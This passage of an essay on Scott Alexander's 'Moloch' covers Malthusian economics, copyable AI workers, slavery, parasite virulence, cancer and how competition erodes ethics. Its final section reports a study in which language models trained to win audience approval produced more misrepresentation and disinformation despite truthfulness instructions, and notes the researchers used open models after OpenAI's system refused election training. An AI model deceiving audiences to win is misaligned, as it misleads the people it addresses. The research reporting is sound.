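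Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2018), in *Clark's Malthus delusion*, reply that Clark estimates incomes from men's daily wages by assuming that they worked the same number of days every year. If medieval labourers worked fewer days, their annual incomes were lower than he thinks. *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2019) avoids this problem by using the pay of workers hired for a whole year. On that measure, daily wages overstate medieval workers' incomes, and growth began more than two centuries earlier than most people believe. Annual pay seems to me the better measure of income, though workers with annual contracts may not have been typical.

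*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) helps explain how both a Malthusian trap and long periods of prosperity were possible. Plague halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose substantially. As the population recovered, wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. That would be hard to explain if productivity had grown in between, and the paper finds no productivity growth before 1600. Between 1600 and 1800, productivity grew by about 2% a decade.

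But populations grew only slowly in response to higher incomes. A doubling of real incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade, and England took more than a century to recover half of a population loss from plague. If *α* is one half, productivity growth of 2% a decade can support population growth of 4% a decade without a fall in wages. On those estimates, the population would grow that fast only if wages were about 1.6 to 2.5 times the level at which it stopped growing. So even very slow progress could keep people well above subsistence for as long as it continued.

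### How people escaped

Income per head has risen about tenfold in the past two centuries, partly because innovation sped up and partly because land became less important. Coal-fired steam engines replaced work that had needed fields to feed animals and forests to supply fuel. In the model, a smaller *α* means that each extra person lowers income by less. By one estimate, England's population could grow by 0.4% a year between 1570 and 1760 without wages falling, and by 1.5% a year between 1761 and 1850.

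If births had kept rising with income, faster innovation would only have delayed the return to subsistence. In most countries, births eventually fell instead. Demographers call the change from high birth and death rates to low ones the demographic transition. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that women worldwide were having about 2.25 children each, and that more than half of all countries were below 2.1, roughly the number that keeps a population stable. It expected world population to peak in the 2080s.

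Unified growth theory tries to explain the long stagnation and the escape from it with a single model. In Oded Galor and David Weil's 2000 version, *Population, Technology, and Growth*, a larger population produces more ideas, and better technology supports a larger population. For thousands of years this feedback was too slow to make anyone much richer. Eventually technology was changing fast enough to make education worthwhile, and parents began to spend more on each child and have fewer children. Because fertility fell, further progress raised incomes instead of population.

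This explains why the trap lasted so long and why it ended without anyone planning it, but it fits some countries less well. In France, birth rates began to fall in the late eighteenth century, before most children went to school. Falling child mortality, contraception and better-paid work for women also gave people reasons to have fewer children. The argument over causes matters here because some of them could stop working. On any of these accounts, though, the Malthusian link from higher income to more births has broken.

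### Whether large families will restore the trap

The link could return if some people keep having large families and their children do the same. Quiverfull's projection is the simplest example. It assumes that couples in the movement have eight children each, while other couples have two. If the movement starts with 2 people for every 98 others, it would grow to 128 in three generations and make up 57% of the total. Patheos' *Quiverfull* (2012) quotes another projection, in which 10% of the population becomes 68% by the third generation.

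Both projections depend on children staying. If each couple has *b* children and a fraction *r* of them remain in the movement, it grows only when

$$\frac{rb}{2} > 1$$

With eight children per couple, at least a quarter of the children have to stay to keep the numbers level. The table assumes that those who leave have two children per couple, like everyone else, and that nobody joins from outside.

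| Children who stay | Movement's share after one generation | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.5% | 24.6% | 56.6% |
| 80% | 6.0% | 16.4% | 35.1% |
| 50% | 3.8% | 6.8% | 11.3% |
| 25% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.9% |

The last row uses the 80% departure rate given for very religious children in the movement's own article. At that rate, even ten children per couple would only keep the movement the same size.

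However, a group may become better at keeping its children. A reader's comment on *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* cites Henry Harpending and Gregory Cochran's argument that young Amish people who dislike the life can leave, taking with them whatever inherited traits made them dislike it. Each generation would then contain fewer people inclined to go. The comment gives departure rates of 18–24% in the past and 10–15% more recently. Better schools and businesses inside the community could also explain this fall, so it is weak evidence that "Amishness" is inherited, but it does show that losses like Quiverfull's aren't inevitable. With 10–15% leaving, a group needs only about 2.2 to 2.4 children per couple to hold its numbers.

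Fertility could also rise without any strict religious group. In *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (2019), Jason Collins and Lionel Page argued that standard projections leave out the inheritance of fertility. Suppose half of all couples have one child and half have three. The average couple has two children, but three quarters of all children grow up in the larger families, so the average child comes from a family with 2.5 children. If children inherit even a fifth of that difference of 0.5, through genes or upbringing, the next generation averages 2.1 children per couple. Collins and Page projected a larger future population when they used heritable fertility instead of the usual assumption that fertility settles near a fixed level.

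Samuel Arenberg and colleagues replied in 2022, in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*. Their first objection is a general form of the Quiverfull problem, that parents with large families may still produce too few children who go on to have large families. Their second is that fertility is falling in high-fertility groups too. If every group ends up below replacement, the population shrinks no matter how closely children copy their parents, because even the group that comes to dominate is shrinking, though more slowly than the others.

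Both papers can be right about the mechanism, but they differ on which force will be stronger. In the example above, inheritance adds 0.1 children per couple each generation. If housing costs or new entertainment lower the number by 0.3 over the same period, fertility falls. I expect the environment to have the larger effect over a few generations, as it has for more than a century. Over many centuries, Collins and Page have the better case if some inherited disposition leads to large families in the conditions of the time, though the environment may keep changing too fast for that.

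If such a group did appear, the world's spare capacity to grow food wouldn't support its growth for long. One estimate is that the Earth could feed about 56 billion people with existing methods, if everyone were vegetarian and farms everywhere were as productive as the best. That is a little under three doublings from today's population, so a group that doubled every 20 years would reach the limit within 60 years of matching the present world total, unless technology improved or somebody stopped it. For humans, population growth uses up a surplus only when people have more children in times of plenty and productivity can't keep pace. Neither condition holds now, and a return to both would probably take centuries.

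### Workers without a childhood

Copyable software could meet the first condition almost at once. Suppose firms can run any number of copies of an AI worker that does whatever a human worker does. They will add copies as long as each one earns more than it costs to run. In the model, *ρ* becomes the cost of hardware and electricity instead of the cost of raising a child, and the desire for profit replaces the desire for a family. Nothing equivalent to the demographic transition would occur unless owners, or the copies themselves, stopped wanting the extra income.

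Suppose one AI worker needs a kilowatt of electricity, at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, and a $10,000 computer that lasts five years. It would cost about $2,900 a year to run. If it works around the clock at human speed, it does the work of more than four full-time employees, so a person doing the same job could earn only about $650 a year. These figures are invented, but they show how a wage that keeps a machine running could fall far below what a person needs to buy food.

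Cheap labour would make many goods cheaper, which would partly offset the fall in wages, but it wouldn't make land cheaper. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2019), discuss the possibility that machines and people compete for the same scarce resources. If AI workers can earn more from a field by covering it with solar panels than people can by growing wheat on it, food becomes more expensive as wages fall.

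The conclusion changes if machines can't do everything. Where production still needs a human nurse, judge or engineer, each new AI worker makes that person more valuable, much as each new farmhand made land more valuable. Human wages would then rise because human labour would be the scarce input. Wages fall to the machine's running cost only in work where a machine can fully replace a person.

### How fast the copies could multiply

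Copying a program takes minutes, but each running copy needs a chip and power that nothing else is using. The International Energy Agency's 2025 report *Energy and AI* estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected that they would use about 945 by 2030. If all the data centres of 2024 had run only copies of the imaginary one-kilowatt worker, they would have supported about 47 million copies, a small share of the world's labour.

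At the projected pace, electricity use in data centres doubles about every five years. After six doublings, it would roughly equal all the electricity the world generated in 2024, so supply would have to grow long before then. Chips are also doing more work per kilowatt-hour. If that efficiency doubled every two years, the two trends together would double the number of workers about every 17 months. Chips have plenty of room to improve, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts.

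Doubling every seventeen months is extremely fast by human standards, but much slower than the monthly doubling in Bostrom's scenario. At the slower rate, people whose values lower their growth rate by 1% would take more than 900 years, instead of 55, to go from matching their rivals in number to being outnumbered a hundred to one.

This comparison covers only growth. Hardware limits how many copies can run at once, but it does little to limit how quickly one kind replaces another. A data centre can stop one program and start a different one the same afternoon. Suppose owners review their AI workers every week, and at each review the workers that keep a value that makes them less competitive lose 1% of their numbers relative to the rest. The same decline would then take 460 weeks, or just under nine years, without any new chips. Copies also inherit their traits exactly, so the population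 has no protection like the one that comes from 80% of children leaving a strict church. Alexander may therefore be too pessimistic about how soon AI workers would fill the world but still right about how quickly competition could change them.

A full world isn't inevitable in the near term either. The model depends on a resource that nobody can make more of. If AI workers can build chips, power stations and the factories that produce them, these can all grow together, and income per worker needn't fall until land, energy or raw materials run short. The boom could be long, and it would end in a Malthusian economy only if copying continued after it slowed.

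### Who would own the surplus

Even a Malthusian economy has a surplus, which landowners receive as rent. Workers receive a fraction 1 − *α* of output and the rest is rent. If *α* is one half, rent is half of output, however many workers there are. More workers produce more output and therefore more rent, even while each worker earns only enough to survive. Landlords and monasteries used such rents to pay for much of pre-industrial Europe's art.

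If AI workers multiply until their wages only cover their power bills, the owners of land, energy and chips could be richer than anyone has ever been, and could spend some of that wealth on whatever they value. Alexander notes that most people would be left out. Distributing shares widely or giving the public a claim on rents would change that, although people whose labour nobody needs might lack the bargaining power to obtain either. Owners who spend their rents would also fall behind owners who reinvest them, as impatient traders fall behind patient ones in Blume and Easley's model.

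Whether AI workers own themselves matters just as much. If they do, and may spend their earnings on copies of themselves, those that spend everything on copying will soon outnumber the rest, and hardly any will have slack. If firms own them, the firm decides how many to run and what each may do with its time. A firm that wanted its AI workers to have leisure could pay for it out of profits, but it would be like the owner who gives free concerts.

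Limits on copying address the cause more directly. Suppose *α* is still one half, and a law requires anyone who makes a copy to pay it twice its running cost. Each copy can then spend half its pay freely. Firms run only a quarter as many copies, and total output falls by half. But fewer copies also use much less hardware and power, so the output left after running costs falls by only a quarter.

That might be a good bargain if the whole world made it together, but it is dangerous for one country alone, because an otherwise identical neighbour without the law would produce twice as much and could build twice as many weapons. I think a version of Alexander's claim survives for digital workers. If they can be copied freely and are full substitutes for labour, and some input can't grow, they lose their surplus, and a local ban leaves the country that adopts it weaker than its rivals. An enforcer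 would at least have an advantage that nobody had with Malthus's peasants, because large numbers of AI workers need chips and power stations, which are much harder to hide than a copied file.

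## How physical limits and internal policing stop races in living things

An AI worker's need for a chip and electricity is a physical limit, the second of Alexander's four brakes. His main example is slavery, where starving or exhausting people eventually reduces the work they can do. Biologists have studied similar limits in parasites, insects and cancer cells, where they can more easily see how far a race goes and what stops it.

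### What held back slave owners

Alexander takes the slavery example from Moes (1960), who argued in *The Economics of Slavery in the Ante Bellum South* that slaves who could hope for freedom were worth more to their owners than slaves who could not. Roman owners let slaves buy their freedom, sometimes on credit. The American slave owner John McDonogh gave his slaves Saturday afternoons to work for themselves, and let them use their savings to buy more of their time until all of it was their own. About eighty of them sailed for Liberia in 1842, and he estimated that over about sixteen years they had earned him enough to buy twice as many slaves.

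Cruelty can be unprofitable, but competition didn't reliably drive owners away from it. Slaves in the American South rarely bought their own freedom. Alexander blames racist officials who cracked down on the practice. Moes also discusses the laws restricting it, but warns against exaggerating their effect, since legislatures granted exemptions and some owners ignored them. He suspects that many owners disapproved of freeing slaves or never noticed that it could be profitable.

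The Roman case also suggests that the limit depends on how hard slaves are to replace, as well as on the body's need for food and sleep. Under the Republic, when wars brought in a steady supply of captives, owners exploited slaves recklessly. Under the Empire the supply shrank, and owners began to treat slaves as valuable assets. Moes admits that the surviving price records are too few to prove that slave prices rose, though historians generally think they did.

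Coercion could also be profitable. Sutch (2018), in *The Economics of African American Slavery*, reviews sixty years of research and puts the typical return on owning slaves in the South at 6–8% a year, about what other investments earned. In 1974 Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman claimed that owners got hard work mainly through rewards, which would have suited Moes's argument, but other economic historians mostly failed to reproduce their results. Sutch notes that they quoted one traveller's account as evidence of teamwork, when the traveller was describing work under constant threat of the whip.

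Hornbeck and Logan (2025), in *One Giant Leap*, explain how slavery could be profitable and hugely wasteful at once. They estimate that in 1860 an enslaved person cost an owner about $60 a year, half for upkeep and half for the return on the purchase price, while the cost to the enslaved person was between $100 and $420. The lower figure comes from the pay that freed people demanded for working in gangs, about 2.5 times the usual amount. The higher one comes from the extra pay people want for accepting a risk of death, which is a very indirect measure of what slavery cost the enslaved. Even the lower figure is well above $60, but the owner had to consider only his own costs. He would stop making conditions harsher only when doing so was no longer profitable, long after the harm to enslaved people exceeded his gain.

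Hornbeck and Logan think output fell after emancipation because free people chose to work less hard. Allen, Chen and Naidu (2025) estimate that output rose by 9.1%, as freed people left farm work and moved north. Neither result gave slave owners a reason to end slavery, since Allen and colleagues find that emancipation wiped out slave owners' profits.

The cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seeds, made forced labour more valuable, so owners used more of it. Hornbeck and Logan argue that an invention like this can leave a society worse off overall. Alexander expects technology to make slavery worse in a different way, by reducing slaves' need for food and sleep.

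### When competition ruins a population

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin described herders who share a pasture. Each gains by adding another animal, but together their herds destroy the grass. He called this the tragedy of the commons, and thought people could avoid it through government or private ownership. Rankin, Bargum and Kokko (2007) ask in *The Tragedy of the Commons in Evolutionary Biology* how plants and animals avoid it when they can't negotiate.

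Living things often avoid only the worst effects of these races. If all the trees in a wood stayed short, they would get the same light and could put more of their growth into seeds. But a tree that grows taller shades its neighbours, so selection favours height, and the wood as a whole produces less. Rankin and colleagues call this a component tragedy, because the group is worse off but survives. In a collapsing tragedy, the group loses the resource its members were competing over or the cooperation it relied on. For example, when Cape honey bee workers lay their own eggs instead of working, the colony falls apart.

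Selection can drive a population extinct, which biologists call evolutionary suicide. *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics, Promotes Even Distribution of Individuals* includes a model in which animals look for breeding sites. For example, two animals at a site might raise ten offspring each, three might raise five each, and any other number would raise none. A third animal would then cut the site's total from 20 to 15, but it may still do better by staying than by continuing to search and perhaps finding nowhere to breed. In some versions of the model, enough animals stay that the population dies out.

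Nobody knows how often this happens. Populations that have destroyed themselves are hard to study, so looking at the survivors makes natural restraint seem more dependable than it is. Rankin and colleagues suggest that past extinctions may have weeded out species with no defence against the most common kinds of cheating. That process can leave better-defended species behind when there are thousands to begin with, but it would not protect a civilisation with only one planet.

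The survivors have several defences, the simplest of which is diminishing returns. An animal gains little from a territory too large for it to use, and a vampire bat that has just fed loses little by sharing blood with a starving companion. Relatedness also helps, because an animal that ruins a resource for its relatives harms copies of its own genes.

Policing can restrain competition even where family ties are weak. Honey bee workers eat the eggs that other workers lay, so a worker gains little by laying them. Punishment often creates a new problem, because everyone would rather leave the effort to somebody else, but eating an egg takes a bee almost no effort. According to *The evolution of competition and policing*, data from wasps show the most policing in groups whose members are least closely related.

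Enforcement can even be accidental. In *Developmental constraints enforce altruism and avert the tragedy of the commons*, Belcher, Madgwick and colleagues (2022) varied how closely related the cells were within groups of a social microbe. Cooperation persisted even in groups of unrelated cells, where they had expected it to collapse, because a mechanism that prevents errors when the cells form a multicellular body also kept them cooperating.

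### Why parasites stop short of maximum harm

Parasites show exactly how diminishing returns can halt a race. A parasite that multiplies faster usually infects more new hosts each day, but it also kills its present host sooner. The standard model measures its spread by *R*<sub>0</sub>, the number of hosts that one infected host goes on to infect when nobody is immune:

$$R_0 = \frac{b(v)}{m + v + g}$$

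Here *v* is virulence, the extra death rate the parasite causes, and *b*(*v*) is the rate at which an infected host infects others. Hosts die of other causes at rate *m* and recover at rate *g*. The denominator is the rate at which infections end, so an infection lasts 1/(*m* + *v* + *g*) days on average.

A small rise in virulence increases transmission by a proportion *b*′(*v*)/*b*(*v*) and shortens infections by a proportion 1/(*m* + *v* + *g*). The parasite spreads best where the two are equal:

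$$\frac{b'(v)}{b(v)} = \frac{1}{m + v + g}$$

If transmission rose in strict proportion to virulence, *R*<sub>0</sub> would keep rising and the deadliest strain would always win. An intermediate best requires transmission to rise ever more slowly. Suppose that *b*(*v*) is the square root of *v*. The condition then becomes *v* = *m* + *g*. If *m* and *g* add up to 0.1 a day, the results are:

| Virulence (*v*) | New infections per day | Average days infected | *R*<sub>0</sub> | Infections that kill |
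|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 9.1 | 0.91 | 9% |
| 0.025 | 0.16 | 8 | 1.26 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 5 | 1.58 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 2 | 1.26 | 80% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 91% |

The most successful strain in this example still kills half the hosts it infects. Something similar happened after Australia released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control rabbits. The original strain killed more than 99% of infected rabbits. Within a few years the most common strains were milder but still killed most infected rabbits.

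The model assumes that each host carries a single strain. When several strains share a host, a strain that spares the host leaves more for the others to exploit, and Rankin and colleagues report that mixed infections often produce higher virulence. Mixed infections can instead lower virulence if the parasites have to cooperate to do harm.

Now suppose that every host receives a vaccine that removes three quarters of the extra death rate from any strain but does not reduce transmission. At first, the share of infected hosts that die falls from 50% to 20%. But a deadlier strain can now spread for longer before it kills its host, so the best virulence rises from 0.1 to 0.4. Once the parasite reaches that level, the share that die returns to 50%, *R*<sub>0</sub> has doubled to about 3.2, and the strain would kill 80% of infected hosts that were unvaccinated. A vaccine that cut every strain's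 transmission by the same proportion would not change the best virulence.

Marek's disease, a viral infection of chickens, is a real example. In experiments that Andrew Read and colleagues published in 2015, the deadliest strains killed unvaccinated birds so quickly that they shed little virus. Vaccinated birds survived, shed the virus for much longer and infected others. This doesn't prove that vaccination made the disease deadlier over the decades, because farmers also slaughter most chickens young, which raises *m* and so also favours virulence. The vaccine remains very useful to the birds that receive it.

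The drugs in Alexander's account of future slavery would work like the vaccine. A stimulant or sedative that keeps exhausted slaves productive reduces the output their owner loses by treating them harshly, so harsher treatment becomes profitable.

### How bodies came to police their cells

In a major evolutionary transition, things that had reproduced separately begin to reproduce as parts of a larger whole. Genes joined into chromosomes, single cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies. Each union gave its members new opportunities to cheat.

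A gene normally has an even chance of getting into each egg or sperm. One that got into more than half of them could spread even if it harmed the body. That harm would make genes elsewhere in the genome less likely to be passed on, with no gain to offset it, so selection favours any of them that suppress the gene causing it. The biologist Egbert Leigh compared this to a parliament in which the majority restrains a selfish minority.

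Bodies control their cells mainly by controlling reproduction. Most animals begin as a single fertilised egg, so their cells start out almost genetically identical. Early in life, many animals also set aside the cells that will produce eggs or sperm. A liver cell can divide, but its descendants normally die with the body, so any selection for selfish liver cells starts again in each generation.

It can still do great damage in one lifetime. A cell that mutates so that it divides without restraint will outnumber its neighbours, and the result is cancer. Large animals should be in much more danger, as the epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out in the 1970s. If each of *N* cells has the same small chance *p* of starting a fatal cancer, an animal's chance of dying of one is about

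$$1 - e^{-Np}$$

Suppose one person in five dies of cancer, so that *Np* is about 0.22. An elephant has roughly 60 times as many cells. With the same risk per cell, its *Np* would be about 13, and practically every elephant would die of cancer. Lisa Abegglen and colleagues estimated in 2015 that only about one in twenty does. The risk per cell must therefore be about 260 times lower than in humans. Modest changes could produce this difference, because cancer usually takes several mutations. If it took five independent steps, making each about three times less likely would be enough.

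Abegglen's team found what is probably part of the explanation. Humans inherit one copy of the gene TP53 from each parent, and elephants inherit about twenty from each. The gene helps damaged cells stop dividing or self-destruct, and elephant cells self-destructed more readily than human cells after DNA damage. However, most of the extra copies are incomplete, and researchers still disagree about how much they contribute.

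These controls evolved without an outside ruler. Elephants that died young of cancer left fewer calves, so selection between elephants improved the policing inside them. This took a great many elephants, and it worked because an elephant's cells could leave lasting descendants only through its calves. In Tasmanian devils, a cancer that spreads when the animals bite each other has escaped this limit. It has outlived the devil in which it began and has killed a large share of the species.

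The policing also serves mainly the body's reproduction, so selection does less to prevent cancers that appear after an animal has finished breeding. This is one reason cancer is mostly a disease of old age. The cells also give up their independence for the body's success. That is acceptable for cells, but a society that controlled its members' reproduction as tightly would have given up much of what Alexander wants to protect.

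### Which limits protect values

Technology removes some physical limits, leaves others in place and creates new ones, though Alexander writes as if it only removes them. If minds can run as software, making a new person will no longer take nine months, but every copy will still need power. Data centres can also limit harmful mutations better than any animal can, by checking each copy of a program against the original, provided their owners want the copies to stay the same.

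A limit protects a value only if destroying that value also hurts the competitor who does it. A shortage of electricity would restrict the number of AI workers, but it wouldn't protect their leisure, and might make that leisure more expensive. Some slaves had protection because their skilled work was hard to supervise, so their owners needed them to be willing. Better surveillance could weaken that protection without changing the need for food and sleep.

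Enslaved people's need for food and sleep gave Southern owners a reason to feed them and let them rest, but no reason to keep families together. Sutch calculates that an enslaved teenager born and raised in Maryland had a 12–16% chance of being sold to a slave trader during the 1850s.

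## What competition does to the moral conduct of firms, people and AI models

A slave trader in Maryland could tell himself that if he refused to buy a teenager, another trader would. Firms that sell weapons to dictators and doctors who overprescribe opioids can use the same excuse. Alexander's argument implies that the excuse is often sound. If competition is fierce enough, a firm that refuses a sale on moral grounds only changes who makes it, and may go bankrupt as well.

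### When scruples become unaffordable

Shleifer (2004) argues in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* that competition spreads conduct that is often blamed on greed. If a shoe factory hires children because they are cheaper than adults, and then cuts its prices, its rivals earn less, whatever they think of child labour. Shleifer assumes that people spend more on ethical conduct when they are richer, just as they spend more on holidays. As the rivals' incomes fall, they become less willing to pay extra for adult workers. Those with no profit left to give up must hire children or close.

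Bribery can spread in the same way. An importer who bribes a customs officer to ignore a tariff can undercut honest importers, and neither the importer nor the officer has any reason to report the other. A firm that has to bribe an official for a permit it was entitled to anyway has higher costs and a reason to complain. But this kind of bribery can spread too, because in some countries people have to buy their government posts, and those who will extort the most can bid the most. Shleifer also describes how firms in the technology bubble of the 1990s exaggerated their earnings, partly because a firm with a high share price could buy its rivals and one with a low share price risked being bought.

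Shleifer nevertheless expects competition to improve conduct in the long run, because it makes societies richer, and richer people pay more for ethical behaviour and for governments that enforce it. This argument depends on people earning a surplus. If AI workers multiplied until they earned only their running costs, growth would no longer raise their incomes, and the argument wouldn't apply to them.

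### When competition makes no difference

Competition increases the temptation to behave badly, but it also lowers the rewards of doing so. *The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023) shows that under certain conditions these two effects cancel exactly.

Suppose a product costs $10 to make, and a misleading claim raises what every customer will pay by $2. One seller would give up to $3 a sale to be honest. She can tell the truth and keep all her customers by charging $2 less than she would if she lied.

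| Price if she lies | Profit per sale if she lies | Profit per sale if she is honest | Honest profit plus the $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $10 | $8 | $11 |
| $13 | $3 | $1 | $4 |
| $11 | $1 | −$1 | $2 |

Competition lowers the price from row to row, but she always prefers honesty by $1. More generally, let *a* measure how ethically a firm behaves. Each unit it sells then does *W*(*a*) of good, costs *c*(*a*) to make and is worth *φ*(*a*) less to customers. If the firm's concern for doing good is *α*, it chooses the *a* at which

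$$\alpha W'(a) = c'(a) + \varphi'(a)$$

The left side is what the firm gains, by its own values, from behaving slightly better. The right side is the resulting rise in cost plus the price cut needed to keep its customers, and neither side includes the number of competitors.

The result holds only if firms care about harm in proportion to how much they sell and the cost of behaving well rises in proportion to output. Prices must also be flexible. If a regulator fixes a doctor's fee, she can't lower it to compensate patients whom she refuses a false sick note, so she loses more of them as competition increases. Where customers prefer ethical sellers, a fixed price has the opposite effect, because good conduct attracts business.

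The last row of the table shows a more important exception. The seller would still rather be honest, but she would lose $1 on every sale and eventually go bankrupt. Shleifer's argument suggests that she might start lying before then. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, honesty is worth $3 to her however poor she becomes, but Shleifer would expect its value to fall with her income, and she would lie if it fell below $2.

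Firms also differ in their scruples. Dewatripont and Tirole show that if customers reward bad conduct and competition is intense enough, every firm ends up behaving like the least ethical one. A single profit-seeking entrant can have this effect on a market of charities. They cite a study of American hospitals, in which competition from for-profit hospitals led non-profit ones to tie managers' pay and jobs more closely to financial results. *The Morality of Markets. A Critique* (2025) argues, as one of its main objections to the irrelevance result, that competition can drive highly ethical suppliers out of the market, though Dewatripont and Tirole largely concede this point.

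Even then, some ethical conduct survives. If workers will accept lower wages from a firm they respect, or investors will accept lower returns, good conduct reduces the firm's costs. Competition can't remove that advantage, because a less ethical rival would have to pay its workers and investors more.

### Competition can also remove prejudice

Some of the values that competition removes are worth losing. In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), Gary Becker treated prejudice as something employers pay for. If white workers earn $25 an hour and equally skilled black workers earn $20, an employer who insists on hiring white workers pays an extra $5 an hour for each one, and a rival who doesn't share his prejudice can undercut him. As such rivals expand, they bid up black workers' wages.

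Banking offers some evidence because American states relaxed their restrictions on banks at different times from the 1970s, which let economists compare them. Sandra Black and Philip Strahan found in 2001 that deregulation reduced men's wages in banking by about 12% and women's by only about 3%, while women's share of managerial jobs rose. Protected banks seem to have shared their extra profits mainly with men. The wage gap narrowed because men lost more, which is a worse result than Becker's theory might suggest. Ross Levine, Alexey Levkov and Yona Rubinstein later found that deregulation raised black workers' wages relative to white workers' across the wider economy, as new firms found it easier to open and compete for staff.

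However, Becker also argued that an unprejudiced firm will cater to prejudiced customers. If diners refuse to be served by black waiters, a restaurant owner who hires black waiters loses business, so competition favors owners who discriminate.

### The mouse experiments

Laboratory experiments can show how competition affects people's conduct before it has had time to bankrupt anyone. In the best-known experiment, published in 2013, the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people money to let a mouse die. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would have been killed without the experiment, and the researchers paid for the care of the mice that participants saved.

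Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* describes an experiment in which people could accept money in exchange for a mouse's death. Of 124 people who decided alone, 46% accepted €10 or less. Another 72 people bargained in pairs over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. In these pairs, 72% of sellers were willing to trade for €10 or less. In markets with seven buyers and nine sellers, the share was 76%. For goods with no moral significance, the differences between individual decisions and markets were small.

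About a quarter of people kept their scruples, though nobody's livelihood was at stake. *Markets Tempt*, a web page that quotes the original paper, reports that 22.2% of traders in the pairs and 24.1% in the larger markets never traded. Among people who chose alone from a list of prices, 27.1% refused even €50.

The comparison was flawed because people who decided alone chose once, while traders had repeated opportunities to agree. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir later argued that repetition explains much of what looked like an effect of markets. This matters for the theory but may be little reassurance in practice, since people in real markets also face the same temptation day after day.

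An earlier experiment by Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao was closer to an ordinary market. Sellers set a price and chose between a cheap product that harmed a third party and a more expensive one that didn't. Dewatripont and Tirole note that stronger competition did not reduce people's concern for the third party. This fits their theory, because sellers could adjust their prices.

People seem to behave worse when they expect their sacrifice to be useless. Falk, Szech and Thomas Neuber put people in groups of eight and told them that a mouse would survive only if every member gave up €10. Many more people kept the money than when they decided alone. Bartling and Özdemir found that people are less influenced by the excuse that someone else would do it anyway when there is a strong social norm against the act.

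### Forty-five tests of the same question

Because results depend so much on an experiment's design, Huber, Dreber and colleagues asked independent research teams to design their own experiments for *Competition and moral behavior* (2023). They drew 50 designs at random from 95 submissions, and 45 teams delivered working experiments. In January 2022, Huber, Dreber and colleagues randomly assigned 18,123 people, recruited online, to one of these experiments and to either its competitive or its non-competitive version.

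In one experiment, people solved puzzles and reported their own scores for £0.10 per correct answer. The competitive version added a £0.70 bonus for reporting a higher score than another player. In another experiment, people competed at a dull task for a £10 prize and afterwards decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity. Only in the first experiment could behaving badly help people win.

Competition made moral behaviour slightly worse on average, by 0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). If moral behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen competitor would behave better than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 47.6% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

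The effect of competition varied between experimental designs by more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect has a standard deviation of 0.169 across designs, about twice the size of the average effect. If these effects follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between a fall of 0.42 and a rise of 0.25, and competition improves behaviour in about three designs out of ten. A single experiment, even a large one, is therefore weak evidence about competition in general.

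It is unclear why the results differed between designs. Moral conduct affected a person's chance of winning in 26 of the designs and had no effect on it in 19, but this explained little of the variation. There were too few designs to detect a moderate difference between the two groups. The negative effect was clearer among the designs that other teams rated lower in quality. The participants were strangers playing online for small sums, so the results are weak evidence about how a manager who might lose his company would behave.

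### Training language models to win

The next experiment used AI systems as the competitors. In *Moloch's Bargain*, named after Alexander's essay, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts.

For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then played 20 different people, each of whom compared the messages and chose one. El and Zou trained the first model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that had produced it. In a second version, called text feedback, that model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

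After training with text feedback, Qwen's social media posts beat those of its untrained version 57.5% of the time, but its sales pitches won only 50.5%. Llama's pitches won 55.9%. El and Zou then used GPT-4o to look for harmful content:

| Share of messages | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches that misrepresented the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
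| Campaign statements with disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Campaign statements with populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media posts encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Social media posts with disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models had instructions to be truthful. In one case, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone when the product information didn't mention the material. The largest increase was in disinformation in Qwen's posts, which rose 188.6%, from about one post in 60 to one in 21. Llama's posts contained less disinformation after training, even though they won more often.

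The pattern was weaker with a second simulated audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. Models trained with text feedback won even more often on average. Misrepresentation and populism increased, but disinformation in campaign statements barely rose on average across the two training methods, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Depending on its audience, a model can therefore become more persuasive without producing more disinformation.

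In the sales results, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by about 40% while its pitches hardly became more successful, so some of the harm may be a side effect of training rather than something winning required. Training other copies of the model on randomly chosen messages would help to distinguish these explanations.

El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This supports the simulation as a test of persuasion. But the participants never received the products, so the study didn't measure how they would react to discovering a false claim, such as that a watch case was silicone. Real customers can return products, leave bad reviews and sue, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented claims.

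When the researchers tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election material, the company's system rejected the job. They found no similar restriction on sales or social media material. They could still run the election experiment because anyone can download and train Qwen and Llama.

### Small effects and repeated selection

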